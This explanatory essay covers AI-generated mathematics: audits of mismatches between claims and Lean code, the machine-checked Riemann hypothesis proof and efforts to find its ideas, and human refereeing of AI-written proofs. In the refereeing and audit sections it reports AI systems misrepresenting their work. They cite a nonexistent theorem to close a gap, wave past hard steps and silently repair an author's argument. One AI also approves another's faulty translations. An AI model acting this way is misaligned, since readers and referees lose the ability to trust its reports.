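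The theorem is also little help in estimating how often translations go wrong in practice. Neither Navier–Stokes mismatch is related to undecidability. When users asked GPT-6 Astra about the mismatches, it explained each one in a little over three minutes. But the users had named the exact lemma or equation and said they suspected a mistranslation, so its answers don't show that it would find such problems unprompted.

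Meta's attempt to formalize 26 mathematics textbooks in the spring of 2026 is better evidence of what can go wrong at scale. The project produced 45,000 declarations and about 500,000 lines of Lean, and relied mainly on other AI systems to check that the declarations matched the books. Members of the Lean community soon objected. Jack McCarthy looked at one book for which Meta claimed to have formalized 56% of the target statements, and couldn't find one without a fatal error. Brian Nugent reported that in the algebraic geometry book, the system had apparently proved only what Mathlib already contained. These forum comments are about individual books, so they don't give an error rate for all 26, but they show that one AI system's approval of another's translation can be very weak evidence that the translation is accurate.

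### Eigner, Süli and Hollós's audit

Eigner and colleagues propose a procedure for finding mismatches. They distinguish three things that people often confuse: the claim (what the author wrote), the artefact (the code that someone runs), and the verdict (the tool's output). If the tool is reliable, the verdict is correct for the artefact, but only an additional check can show that the artefact matches the claim.

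The procedure first copies the claims word for word into a list and freezes it, so that nobody can quietly replace a hard claim with an easier one after a check fails. If a claim is ambiguous, the list includes every reading that matters. The rules also forbid an AI system from adding undisclosed assumptions or silently repairing the author's argument, as ChatGPT did with the cubic polynomial.

Each tool's code must come directly from the frozen claims, not from another tool's code, because otherwise one misreading could spread to every tool. The auditor, which can be an AI system, sees only the claims, the source and the finished code, so it can't take the code writer's reasoning as evidence.

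Two of the audit's tests are especially useful. In a literal back-translation, the auditor describes exactly what the code does, for example "the code checks the identity for a=2, b=3 only", and compares this with the claim. In a perturbation test, the auditor changes one assumption or number and runs the check again. If the check still passes when it shouldn't, the code didn't use that part of the claim. A perturbation test would expose the problem with the `sInf` translation, because Lean accepts the same identity for any polynomial, whether or not n* exists.

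The audit ends with one of five verdicts. If several apply, the one highest in this table counts. The examples are mine.

| Verdict | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Statement changed | The code establishes something else | The Lean file for Lech's conjecture |
| Undecided | Nobody can settle yet whether they match | A claim with two possible readings |
| Not proven | A faithful attempt failed | The wrong factorisation of the cubic, if translated literally |
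| Proof changed | The claim holds, but by a different argument | The Navier–Stokes theorem |
| Faithful | The audit found no difference | The odd-square theorem, if it is only about natural numbers |

A changed statement comes first because readers would mistake it for an answer to the author's question.

Eigner and colleagues tried the checking stage on two claims, using Wolfram Language, MATLAB and Lean. The first was that 6 divides n³ − n for every natural number n. Wolfram Language and Lean both proved it. MATLAB couldn't prove it directly, so the AI system running the tools had it check the six possible remainders of n divided by 6. The back-translation flagged that the reason six cases are enough appeared only in a comment, which MATLAB doesn't check.

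The second claim was that the largest value of xe^(−x) for x ≥ 0 is 0.37. The true maximum is 1/e, or about 0.36788, so the procedure split the claim into two readings. Lean disproved that the maximum is exactly 0.37 and proved that it rounds to 0.37. Only the author can say which reading they meant. MATLAB found the right value but couldn't show that it was the maximum.

Eigner and colleagues demonstrated the audit on two easy claims and did not run it in full on either. They haven't measured how many mismatches it catches or how much time it takes. The same AI system wrote the code for all three tools and the back-translations, so it could have misread a claim the same way three times. Eigner and colleagues suggest repeating a sample of audits with a different model or a human reviewer. They also propose a test set of claims whose correct verdicts are known in advance, which seems to me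 the most important next step.

### Statistics, code and simulation

Most research has no equivalent of Lean, but its code can also fail to match the claim it is meant to test. Suppose a paper claims that group B scores higher than group A. A script can return p < 0.05 and still test a different claim, perhaps because it leaves out some participants or skips a correction for multiple comparisons. To match the paper, the script must use the same population, test and corrections.

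Eigner and colleagues built a second tool for statistics, which runs each analysis in both Python and R. It freezes all the code before the first run, so nobody can adjust the settings after seeing a result. If the author hasn't named a test for a comparison, the tool runs both a standard test and a rank-based one. Published rules set other details, such as the significance threshold of 0.05. It can report that the data support a claim, don't support it or are inconclusive, but never that the claim is proved.

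If Python and R give the same results, the arithmetic is probably right for that dataset and analysis plan, but the plan may still be wrong. A perturbation test can also help. If a paper says outliers were excluded, you can put them back and rerun the script. If no number changes, the script probably never excluded them.

Similarly, a program can pass its tests without doing what the user wanted. Eigner and colleagues cite a 2023 study that made the tests in a standard coding benchmark more thorough. A substantial share of the AI-written solutions that had counted as correct then failed.

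For a simulation, an auditor would compare the equations, boundary conditions, units and grid with the paper's description. Eigner and colleagues have not built a version for simulations, and they describe the statistics tool without evaluating it. A simulation can match the paper exactly and still be a poor model of the real system, which researchers can only find out by comparing it with data.

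## Finding the ideas in the machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Levent Alpöge released his proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 as Lean code without a paper. Within about a day, mathematicians had very good reason to believe the theorem, but nobody could explain why it was true. Mathematicians normally pick up a proof's ideas by reading it closely enough to be convinced. Here they were convinced because software had checked the proof, so people have had to take the code apart to look for the ideas.

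### What the hypothesis says

The zeta function starts as a sum:

ζ(s) = 1/1^s + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

*The Riemann Hypothesis, drawn*, an illustrated introduction that Claude Fable 5.2 wrote at the request of Casey Dunn (2026), explains why facts about ζ are also facts about primes. Every whole number is a product of primes in exactly one way, so the sum equals a product with one factor, 1/(1 − p^−s), for each prime p.

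The sum has a total only when the real part of s is above 1, but there is exactly one smooth way to extend ζ to every complex number except 1. The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on (the trivial zeros), and at infinitely many other points. The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, is that all these other points have real part ½.

Maier (2026) notes in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the hypothesis gives the best possible bound on how far the count of primes strays from its expected value, and that thousands of published results assume it. The generalized version extends the claim to Dirichlet L-functions, which describe primes in arithmetic progressions, such as the primes ending in 7.

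### The release and its checks

Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic who worked with the company's model Claude, announced proofs of both versions on November 20 in a four-page note. The proofs were 175,187 Lean files with about 17 million lines of code and no comments. According to Maier, a prose version drafted with Claude had passed 250,000 pages, and Alpöge chose not to publish it. Alpöge also wrote that he had not yet mastered large parts of the argument.

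Cutts (2026), in *AI is turning math into a science*, estimates that reading the code at the speed of ordinary prose would take more than 13 working years. But you only need two of the files to find its claims. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, as a treemap*, an interactive map of the archive, shows that one file states the generalized results and another derives all five final theorems from the remaining 175,185 files. The theorem about ζ itself uses Mathlib's existing definition: if ζ(s) = 0, and s is neither a trivial zero nor 1, then the real part of s is ½.

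Andrew Sutherland of MIT compiled everything on the day of the release. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) lists his results as of that evening. The five theorems used only Lean's three standard axioms, the Mathlib files were identical to the official ones, and Lean's kernel accepted every module in a replay. Two independent kernels, nanoda and con-leche, also accepted the 61.6-gigabyte exported proof. Con-leche took only 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64 processor threads, and its comparison mode confirmed that the five theorems matched the trusted statements. Older versions of two checkers could not process the file because they didn't support one kind of definition in it, so they neither accepted nor rejected the proof.

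Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo ran a separate check on the university's servers. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) reports that the compile, the axiom audit, the kernel replay and a nanoda run had finished without errors by November 21. He also explains why the Lean statements match what mathematicians mean by the two hypotheses. He and Sutherland both ran their checks with Claude Code, a coding agent from the company that produced the proof. This matters little, because both published enough for other people to repeat the checks without Claude Code.

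The joint statement *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) appeared the same day and expressed "full confidence" in the proof. It answered Buzzard's four questions in turn. Experts had vetted Mathlib's definition of the hypothesis. Dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same export file. Two tools had confirmed that the theorem matched the definition, and several kernels had accepted the proof.

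The statement lists Lean's official kernel among the programs that had checked the exported proof, but Maier reports that the kernel was still checking it on the morning of November 22. This discrepancy gives little reason to doubt the proof, because the kernel had already accepted every module in Sutherland's and Rubinstein's replays.

### An upper bound on a sum over primes

Alpöge's note gives a first clue to the ideas. Maier reports that it traces the argument back to Stepanov's method, which proved a version of the Riemann hypothesis for curves over finite fields. Such a curve has finitely many points, and the method shows that there can't be too many:

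1. Find a function on the curve that isn't zero everywhere but vanishes at each of the points you want to count.
2. Arrange for it to vanish m times over at each point, as x³ vanishes three times at 0.
3. If the function has degree D, it has at most D zeros when you count repeats, so there are at most D/m points.

With degree D = 1,000 and multiplicity m = 10, there are at most 100 points. The bound tightens as m increases relative to D.

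Whole numbers have no obvious counterpart to vanishing ten times over. Alpöge credits Claude with the idea of imitating such vanishing through a chain of theta lifts. A theta lift turns one automorphic form, a highly symmetric function, into another with a different group of symmetries. For a sum over numbers up to x, the chain has about √x lifts, or about 1,000 when x is a million.

This makes the chain of theta lifts a good candidate for the decisive step, but the evidence is an author's recollection of an argument he says he doesn't fully understand. To check it, someone has to find out whether the code depends on the chain as he describes.

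Bartosz Naskręcki's illustrated atlas, *How the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis is put together* (2026), divides the code's argument into 14 components and finds one hard estimate among them. The estimate concerns sums like this one:

G(y) = Σ Λ(n)(y/n − 1) − y log y + (1 + γ)y

The sum runs over whole numbers n up to y. Λ(n) is log p if n is a prime p or a power of p, and 0 otherwise. The constant γ is about 0.577. The last two terms subtract most of what the sum would be if the primes were spread as expected.

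For y = 10, the sum over 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 8 and 9 is about 9.11, and the last two terms subtract 7.25, so G(10) is about 1.86. G always includes the constant log 2π, which is about 1.84, so the error is about 0.02. If the Riemann hypothesis is true, the size of the error never gets much above 0.046√y, so at y = 1,000,000, where the sum is about 12 million, the error is at most about 46.

A zero off the line would break this limit. If one had real part 0.6, it would add to the error a wave whose height grows like y^0.6. Because the wave both rises and falls, an upper bound that grows more slowly is enough to rule it out, even without a lower bound. The atlas describes such an upper bound. For any small ε, the proof shows that a certain combination of these sums stays below x^(½ + 9ε) for every x between Y and Y^(3/2), where Y can be as large as you like. With ε = 0.005, the bound is x^0.545,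 which grows slowly enough to rule out a zero with real part 0.6.

The sums enter the combination with positive weights, which keeps the zero's contribution from cancelling. A symmetry of ζ finishes the proof, because it pairs every zero left of the line with one to the right.

### Turning the hard estimate into a hypothesis

The atlas also tests whether this is the right place to divide the proof. You assume the bound instead of proving it, so the new theorem is "if the bound holds, then the Riemann hypothesis is true". You then check this theorem without the code that proves the bound. If the kernel accepts it, the analysis that leads from the bound to the zeros is complete and relies on no other deep fact about primes. Two kernels accepted this theorem, and Lean's kernel accepted a similar one for the generalized version.

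A programmer can divide a proof this way at any point, but some divisions are uninformative. For example, "If the Riemann hypothesis is true, then it is true" also compiles. Here, the bound for ζ alone follows from the hypothesis and can be used to prove it, so assuming the bound assumes a great deal. The division is still informative because the bound is a claim about a sum over primes, to which Alpöge's chain of theta lifts can be applied, whereas the hypothesis is a claim about zeros.

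The atlas lists chains of theta lifts, Galois representations and bounds from Iwasawa theory among the tools used to prove the bound. It links these steps to the relevant lines of Lean code, but only some of the steps have been checked separately from the complete proof.

### Rubinstein's guide to the zeta case

Rubinstein instead tried to write out the argument in the language of classical number theory, with help from Claude, Codex and Gemini. He posted a 164-page guide the day after the release and a 265-page second version a day later.

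The guide covers the Riemann zeta function but not the other L-functions. It deduces the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality, which limits how large a weighted sum over prime powers can get, together with two estimates for Dirichlet characters (the repeating sequences that define Dirichlet L-functions). It proves the two estimates from published theorems but only reduces the main inequality to thirteen numbered hypotheses, none of which it proves outright.

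Rubinstein and Naskręcki both trace the difficulty to an upper bound on a sum over primes. Their agreement is encouraging, although both used Alpöge's note as a guide.

The Lean code proves the theorem without assumptions, so the thirteen hypotheses don't make it conditional. They are statements that the written explanation still assumes. Someone has to check that each one matches something the code proves. Bastounis and colleagues found changes when an AI system translated a written proof into Lean, and similar mistakes can happen in the other direction. A draft can turn a precise Lean lemma into a classical-looking statement that is slightly too strong, and Lean won't catch the error because its kernel doesn't check the written text.

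The second version also works through the simplest case in full, using the lemniscate, a figure-eight curve closely connected to the Gaussian integers. In a small case, a reader can do the computations by hand and see which complications are needed only in the general case.

Special cases can also hide the idea. Someone who studied the unit-distance construction only for the Gaussian integers would see how splitting primes produces many neighbours but would miss the growing degree, because the degree there is fixed at 2. If the key to the Riemann proof is the length of its chain of theta lifts, a special case is useful only if the chain can grow in it.

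### Maps of the code

A dependency graph has a point for each result and an arrow to every result that uses it. To look for a contribution, you can work backwards from the final theorem, ignoring anything you never reach. You can then look for bottlenecks, which are results that every route from the deeper material to the theorem passes through. You can turn a bottleneck into a hypothesis, as Naskręcki did, or compare its ingredients with the literature and cross off what is already known. Rubinstein's guide includes a census of the published results that the Lean code uses, which should help with that comparison.

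How often other results use a lemma is a poor guide to its importance. A proof may use its central estimate only once and use a routine lemma, such as one for adding two inequalities, thousands of times.

The treemap's script counted 17,374,215 lines. The longest chain of files in which each imports the next has 203 files. If you sorted the files into levels by their depth in the import graph, a level would have more than 850 files on average. The archive is thus much wider than it is deep, as you would expect if Claude had proved many similar cases separately.

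The treemap is more useful for locating files than for understanding them. An automatic classifier assigns each file to a field of mathematics, but only about half of its labels match those from a language model that read the same files. The treemap also highlights files that seem to match the steps in Alpöge's timeline. The GitHub user jae-63 found these matches by searching for names and reading part of the code, and the treemap marks some of them as weak.

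The neuroscientist Tony Zador used a dependency graph to ask whether AI-found proofs combine more areas of mathematics than human ones. For *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* (Zador), he and Claude sorted the steps of five Lean proofs into 35 fields. The Riemann proof had steps in 12 fields, the most of the five, and it also had the highest share of links connecting steps in different fields, at 29%.

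This fits the view that the proof's contribution is an unusual combination of existing tools. Zador writes that mathematicians have so far found nothing in the proof that amounts to a new kind of mathematics. But he compared only two AI-found proofs with three human ones, and sorted files partly by their names. He also warns that he is not a mathematician and that the whole analysis was automatic. Even a reliable version of the analysis could show only that the proof draws on many fields, not which of the connections are new.

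### From 17 million lines to 76,000

On November 25, five days after the release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a much shorter Lean proof of the same five theorems. According to Rubinstein, it is a rewrite of the original code, in a compact edition of about 76,000 lines and a readable edition of about 300,000. The compact edition is about 1/230 the length of the original, and reading it at Cutts's speed would take 16 eight-hour days instead of 13 years.

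Rubinstein checked the compact edition the next day. All 794 files compiled, the proof used only the three standard axioms, and comparator confirmed that the five statements were unchanged. Six kernels accepted the proof in a five-hour run. His computing cluster didn't allow comparator's sandbox, but Sutherland's runs with a sandbox gave the same result.

Shortening the proof helps readers find its ideas in two ways. If a correct shorter proof omits a step, the theorem didn't need that step, however long it was. And if a rewrite replaces hundreds of similar lemmas with one general lemma, readers can see from it what the others had in common.

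A shorter proof isn't always easier to understand. Of the two editions, the readable one is four times as long. In Lean, a single word such as `ring` can stand for a long calculation, so an author can save many lines without explaining anything. The kernel also accepts a proof with no explanation of why anyone would think of a long chain of theta lifts, or of which lemmas were already in the literature.

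Zador suggests that we feel we understand a theory when it is small enough to run in our heads. By that standard, 76,000 lines are still far too many. A hint in Gowers's sense might take only a few sentences, but it would leave out whatever an expert can fill in. A complete Lean proof has to include those steps, so to get a hint from it, somebody has to decide what an expert already knows.

### Tao's ordering and the idea of digestion

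Mathematicians call a proof digested when people have reworked it until experts can follow and reuse its ideas. On the day of Alpöge's release, Tao (2026) listed three new AI-assisted results, from most to least digested, in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. All three have Lean code.

| Result | State of the proof on November 20 |
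|---|---|
| Fluids without viscosity (Euler equations) can develop a singularity with no outside force | Human-readable paper |
| Fluids with viscosity (Navier–Stokes equations) can too | Technically readable and clear in outline, but in need of a proper write-up |
| Generalized Riemann hypothesis | Lean code only |

The middle row shows how much an expert can learn from an outline. Tao could say that the proof follows one of the routes people had expected. It uses a computer to build an approximate solution that repeats its shape at smaller and smaller scales, then shows rigorously that an exact solution lies nearby. For the Riemann proof, he could only say that it seemed to use the full power of modern work on the Langlands program (a network of links between number theory and symmetry) and arithmetic geometry. He expected it to take some time to digest, but noted that there was at least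 a human author to ask.

A month earlier, *An experimental AI-math challenge* (Tao, 2026) had proposed a way to compare different write-ups of an argument. The challenge concerned a weaker goal, ruling out Siegel zeros, which are hypothetical zeros very close to 1 of certain L-functions. Tao's test case is a problem from the time of Gauss, which is to find every d for which adding √−d to the fractions gives a number system whose whole numbers factorise uniquely. Nine values work, the largest being 163.

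Suppose there were a tenth imaginary quadratic field with class number one, and let its discriminant be −d. By a standard formula, its L-function has the value π/√d at 1. For large d this value is so small that the function must have a zero roughly 1/√d away from 1. An argument that rules out such zeros with explicit constants therefore gives a maximum for d, and a stronger argument gives a lower maximum. Dorian Goldfeld's method from 1976 gave e^7000, and Joseph Oesterlé later lowered this to e^55. Tao asked people to have AI systems do the same tedious calculation of the maximum for each new manuscript or digestion.

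The test is appealing because it compares versions of a proof numerically. But it measures the strength of an argument, and the strongest version may be the hardest to read. It would also need some adapting for the Riemann proof. The finished theorem rules out Siegel zeros in every version of the proof, so a comparison would have to start from the constants in an intermediate step, such as Rubinstein's main inequality.

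### Technical debt

Programmers call it technical debt when a shortcut works now but will make later changes harder. Henry Cohn, who works on sphere packing, applied the term to mathematics in a September guest post on Tao's blog. *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* (Cohn, 2026) argues that mathematics is about understanding, and that writing down an impenetrable solution is "barely progress at all".

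Cohn's reason is partly practical. People who need an answer often don't know which question to ask until they understand the subject. They also have to rebuild an idea for themselves before they can use it. Cohn writes that Shinichi Mochizuki's claimed proof of the ABC conjecture, even if it is valid, has had little of the impact one would hope for, because other mathematicians haven't been able to fully understand it. By contrast, Maryna Viazovska's solution to a problem that Cohn had worked on for years opened up lines of work that he could join.

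The Mochizuki example applies only partly to the Riemann proof. Mathematicians couldn't follow Mochizuki's argument and had no certificate that it was correct. Alpöge's proof has been machine-checked, so they know they won't put in the effort of reading it only to find a fatal gap.

Tao (2026) had raised a related worry on Mastodon on September 3, when the Navier–Stokes problem was still open. Engineers and weather forecasters already simulate fluids successfully, so they would gain little from the answer alone. Most of the problem's value lay in what the field would learn while solving it. Tao feared that a mainly AI-generated solution might appear in a form that "contaminates the problem as a source of further advances". By November he could describe the strategy of the unforced Navier–Stokes proof in a sentence, so the worst case hasn't happened there. It is too early to say whether people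 will keep working on the problem now that they know the answer.

### Using a theorem before anyone understands it

Cutts argues that anyone who trusts Lean to check proofs has no grounds for denying that the 17 million lines of code it accepted are a proof. She contrasts this with the view of the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg, who said a year before the release that he wouldn't count a huge Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis as a proof. "I just don't care that that exists," he said, because the point of a proof is to produce understanding.

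Many uses of the theorem need only its statement. In 1976 Gary Miller described a fast primality test, but his guarantee that it never makes a mistake assumed the generalized Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions. The guarantee no longer needs that assumption, and people can rely on it without knowing what a theta lift is. Cohn's claim that understanding and utility are inseparable is too strong for cases like this one.

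People who rely on the certificate need to read the statement carefully. According to the treemap, the five theorems don't cover Dedekind zeta functions, which belong to larger number fields. In 1967 Christopher Hooley showed that if the hypothesis holds for those functions, infinitely many primes p give 1/p a repeating decimal of the greatest possible length, p − 1 digits. Alpöge's certificate doesn't remove that condition. Someone would have to know how the proof works to extend Alpöge's result to Dedekind zeta functions, and Cohn's argument applies fully to that task.

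Mathematicians can come to understand a proof after a machine has checked it. Torres reports that Konstantin Kakaes of Quanta predicted on the day of the release that mathematicians would probably accept the proof before anyone understood it, if the code held up. Within six days of the release, mathematicians had an atlas, a partial guide and a proof 230 times shorter. Aaronson still expects distilling the ideas to take years, and the thirteen hypotheses in Rubinstein's guide suggest he may be right.

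Checking the proof before understanding it also has an advantage, because people who study Alpöge's code are at least explaining something true. Alessandro Masullo's 940-page human-written draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis came out on the same day, and readers using AI models reported problems in it within hours.

But the Riemann hypothesis is the most famous problem in mathematics, and volunteers with large servers started on the proof the same afternoon. Most of the problems in OpenAI's October release won't attract that kind of attention. Cohn points out that mathematicians get less credit for polishing a discovery than for making one, even if they understand it better, and that reading AI-written proofs can be exceptionally unpleasant. If an ordinary result has a valid certificate, nobody may ever work out the ideas in its proof.

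## How human referees judge machine-made proofs

More than half of the papers in OpenAI's October release have no Lean proof of their main result. Anyone who wants to rely on one of these papers has to read it or trust someone who has. Mathematicians normally leave this reading to a referee, an expert whom a journal editor asks to judge a submitted paper.

A referee considers whether the proof is correct and new, whether the result matters, and whether other mathematicians can follow the paper. Few referees check every line. Most concentrate on the steps where they expect trouble, and they read faster if they know the author's earlier work or the writing suggests that the author understands the subject.

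These shortcuts rely on what human authors do before they submit. AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), a set of recommendations from an advisory group at the Institute for Advanced Study, describes the norm that authors understand the argument, have checked it themselves and take full responsibility for it. An AI-written manuscript may reach the referee before anyone has understood it. Fluent writing is also a poor sign of care, because a model can write just as smoothly about a step it has skipped. In Castelvecchi's *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?* (2026), the Harvard mathematician Lauren Williams says that AI models can produce "something that looks pretty convincing" but contains a mistake that takes a long time to find. That was in May, before the August and October releases, and referees were already struggling to keep up.

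### How First Proof ran its second batch

Williams is an organizer of First Proof, whose second batch is the most careful published trial of refereeing AI-written proofs. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues ran the trial between March and June and describe how they did so in *First Proof Second Batch* (2026).

The organizers asked mathematicians for problems that had come up in their own research and that they had solved in at most eight pages, without publishing the solution or putting it online. Contributors could discuss a problem with an AI system only if the provider kept no data. They also had to write down in advance what was new about their proof and how hard it had been to find. Another expert checked each human solution. In late April, the contributors gave the candidate problems to several strong public models for up to 30 minutes each. The organizers dropped two problems whose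 answers followed quickly from published results. The models solved none of the ten problems in the final set.

The organizers ran all four AI systems themselves, so they knew that nobody had helped the systems. Each system received the ten problems at once and had 24 hours to return solutions of up to 12 pages each. One system was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro with a single prompt. The others were harnesses from three university teams. A harness is a program that calls public models many times and combines the results.

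Thirty experts refereed the solutions, most of them at a two-day meeting at Harvard. Each solution carried a random animal name and went to two or three referees, who knew that an AI system had written it but not which one. They graded it on a four-step scale:

- Essentially flawless: the referee has only stylistic complaints.
- Minor revisions: there are a few errors that an author can readily correct.
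- Major revisions: the strategy may work, but fixing it would take significant work.
- Reject: the strategy is not clearly worth saving.

Referees classed a solution with a mathematical gap as needing minor revisions if they would trust a competent specialist to fix the gap without showing the result to anyone. Otherwise, it needed major revisions.

### Results by system

The editors combined the referees' reports into one decision per solution. The first two grades counted as a pass.

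| System | Main model | Flawless | Minor | Major | Rejected | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | $3,186 |
| Moonshot Harness (UCLA) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | $117 |
| Momus (Princeton) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 | $1,014 |

Seventeen of the 39 solutions passed, and seven of the ten problems had at least one passing solution. ProofCouncil returned nothing for one problem because OpenAI's servers kept failing, and the Princeton team reported that at least four calls in its run showed signs of corruption. With only ten problems, a difference of one pass between systems means little, but ProofCouncil cost 27 times as much as ChatGPT for one more pass.

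The organizers told referees to grade any correct and comprehensible proof at minor revisions or better, however bad its writing or citations, so a solution could pass even if a journal would have rejected it. Three solutions to a problem about Möbius bands, for example, passed although they followed a recent paper by Richard Schwartz without proper credit, and two even copied its labels B, T, D and H. One referee, evidently Schwartz himself, called the omission "pretty shocking". Abouzaid and colleagues write that a journal would probably have rejected one of these solutions immediately if a person had submitted it. The scale therefore measures correctness fairly cleanly, but editors would need to assess qualities such as writing and citation separately.

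### Where the solutions went wrong

The most common pattern was to treat routine steps in great detail and then pass quickly over the hard one. One algebra proof stopped to explain that (d − 1) − b = d − b − 1. At the crucial step of another problem, ChatGPT wrote that the claim followed from standard arguments and cited several important but unrelated works. This pattern can mislead a referee who samples passages to decide how closely to read the rest, because most passages will look meticulous.

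Referees also flagged missing or wrong references in at least 23 of the 39 solutions. The worst case was a geometry problem by Larry Guth, on which every system failed. ChatGPT cited one of Guth's earlier papers for a theorem that was essentially the statement it had to prove, then deduced the answer in a few lines. The paper contains no such theorem, but a referee who trusted the citation would have found nothing wrong with the logic.

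Some errors were much harder to see. One problem was whether a heat equation with random noise and a very irregular extra term can settle into more than one long-run distribution. ChatGPT's proof assumed that a published result held at every point, but it holds only at almost every point. ChatGPT had called this property the "key point". The referees thought a non-expert would have trouble isolating the mistake, which is a good reason to send such a paper to a specialist in exactly that area.

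ProofCouncil solved the same problem correctly, and all three referees graded its proof essentially flawless and found it novel. The human authors had needed four to five weeks for their proof. ProofCouncil's took a different route and established a somewhat stronger intermediate result. So referees could recognise a good new argument even when it differed from the human authors' own.

### How far the referees agreed

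In the editors' summaries, no referee passed a solution that another rejected. Most disagreements were about how much work a repair would take. The hardest decision concerned a ProofCouncil solution about matroids, structures that generalise linear independence. The proof relied on a supposedly known fact with two citations, but one covered only a special case and the other was irrelevant. The referees thought the fact was probably true and spent a lot of time looking for a proof. They debated whether to recommend major revisions or rejection, and the editors rejected the solution.

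This level of agreement is encouraging, but the referees worked in the same building and could ask each other mathematical questions. They also had advantages that a journal referee rarely has. The solutions were short, someone already knew the right answer, and the referees could compare each solution with a human proof of at most eight pages. First Proof also gave each of them modest research funding.

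Doing the same for OpenAI's October release would be hard. At First Proof's rate of 30 experts for 39 solutions, 722 manuscripts would need about 555 experts. This estimate assumes papers of up to 12 pages, but one of the October papers has 199.

### An audit of the August proofs

Volunteers have tried something closer to ordinary refereeing on the ten results that OpenAI released in August. In *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) reviewed 18 reports on these proofs that their own project had gathered and found no surviving confirmed error in any main result.

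This evidence is weaker than First Proof's. Three of the ten chapters have only one report each, and in several reports the referee accepts parts of a proof without rederiving them. The project allows AI-assisted reports if a person checks and adopts them, and it is not always clear from the archive how much of a report a person wrote. Sienicki and Sienicki acknowledge these limits and use the label "verification incomplete" for steps that nobody has checked deeply enough to judge. This seems better than counting every favourable report as a full check.

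They also describe an error by a reviewer. Chapter 6 is about a game that two players play many times. One lemma assumes that, after the players have won certain rounds, their average chance of losing each remaining round is above some threshold δ. In an early report, the reviewer objected that the lemma had this backwards and should have failed. But the reviewer had worked from text extracted from the PDF by software, which had dropped the bar that turns "win" into "lose". The objection was reasonable for the altered formula, which had a counterexample. The reviewer's side withdrew it after someone looked at the typeset page.

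Two referees found no error in Chapter 8, which proves an inequality about volumes, but they disagreed about the write-up. One asked for minor revisions, and the other asked for major revisions because several analytic steps were too compressed for anyone to check independently. Sienicki and Sienicki decline to average the two recommendations. This is sensible because the stricter referee identified particular steps that still need an argument, and the other referee did not supply one.

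### The October withdrawals

OpenAI withdrew three of its October manuscripts within a day of releasing them. A sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others depended on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). One of the three concerned Weil classes on certain eight-dimensional spaces, a special case of the Hodge conjecture.

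OpenAI attached an explanation of the flaw to each withdrawn paper. It also revised 14 other manuscripts, according to 金融界's Chinese news report *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026). The revisions included repairing proofs, correcting statements, clarifying assumptions and dependencies, and fixing an outdated citation. A company spokesperson said that OpenAI welcomes scrutiny, fixes mistakes where it can and withdraws papers it can't fix. Leech and colleagues wrote on October 10 that they consider repairs on this scale normal for mathematics at the frontier.

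It's unclear from the Chinese report who found the sign error or how. The discovery would be evidence for refereeing if a mathematician spotted the error by reading, but for automatic screening if it came from a model that OpenAI ran after the release.

The 17 affected manuscripts are 2.4% of the release. This figure covers only what people or programs had found in the first few days, and some of the revisions were not to proofs, so it can't serve as an error rate. The withdrawals show a problem with judging papers one at a time. A referee could have checked either of the two dependent papers line by line, accepted the construction it cited, and approved a theorem with no valid proof.

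### Rules for laboratories, authors and referees

The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI) has nine members, including Timothy Gowers, Martin Hairer and Edward Witten. AGMAI says OpenAI approached some of them about an external advisory board, and they chose to form an independent group instead. Hairer (2026) adds in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* that members are unpaid and, apart from confidentiality requirements, have signed nothing that limits what they say in public.

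The group published its recommendations on September 29, a week before the October release, after a survey that drew more than 600 replies. It first asks laboratories to stop testing advanced mathematical problems on models that other scientists can't use. The remaining recommendations are for laboratories that do so anyway. Alonso (2026), in *Reseña de «Responsible release of AI-generated mathematics»*, summarises them in Spanish:

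- Put results in independent repositories, under strict technical protocols.
- Be fully transparent about the computing process behind each result.
- Pay for the study of the results through grants or conferences that outside non-profit institutions run.
- Give researchers fair access to the technology.

These recommendations are for laboratories, so they create no new duties for referees. They would make a referee's job easier, because a referee could see how the model reached a result and ask someone to fund the time to study it.

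OpenAI followed them in part. It set up protocols for revising and citing the papers, estimated the computing it had used, and promised to fund workshops on major AI results. But it put the manuscripts in its own GitHub repository and was still looking at community-hosted alternatives. Its ten summaries of the model's reasoning fell well short of full transparency, and it had not released the model. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI maths release*, the mathematicians advising OpenAI described the release as "the beginning, not the completion". 金融界 reports that a group of professional mathematicians who campaign to protect mathematics from AI called on colleagues to stop working with OpenAI, and that Terence Tao reposted their statement.

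The rules of preprint servers and journals are mostly older. In January 2023 arXiv, the server where most mathematicians post their papers, told authors to report any significant use of text-generating AI. It added that everyone who signs a paper is responsible for all of its contents, however they produced them. Large publishers such as Elsevier and Springer Nature adopted similar rules around the same time, and asked referees not to upload manuscripts to public AI tools. These policies suit a mathematician who used a chatbot to draft a lemma, but they are harder to apply to a proof that a model found and no person can explain, because nobody can honestly take responsibility for it.

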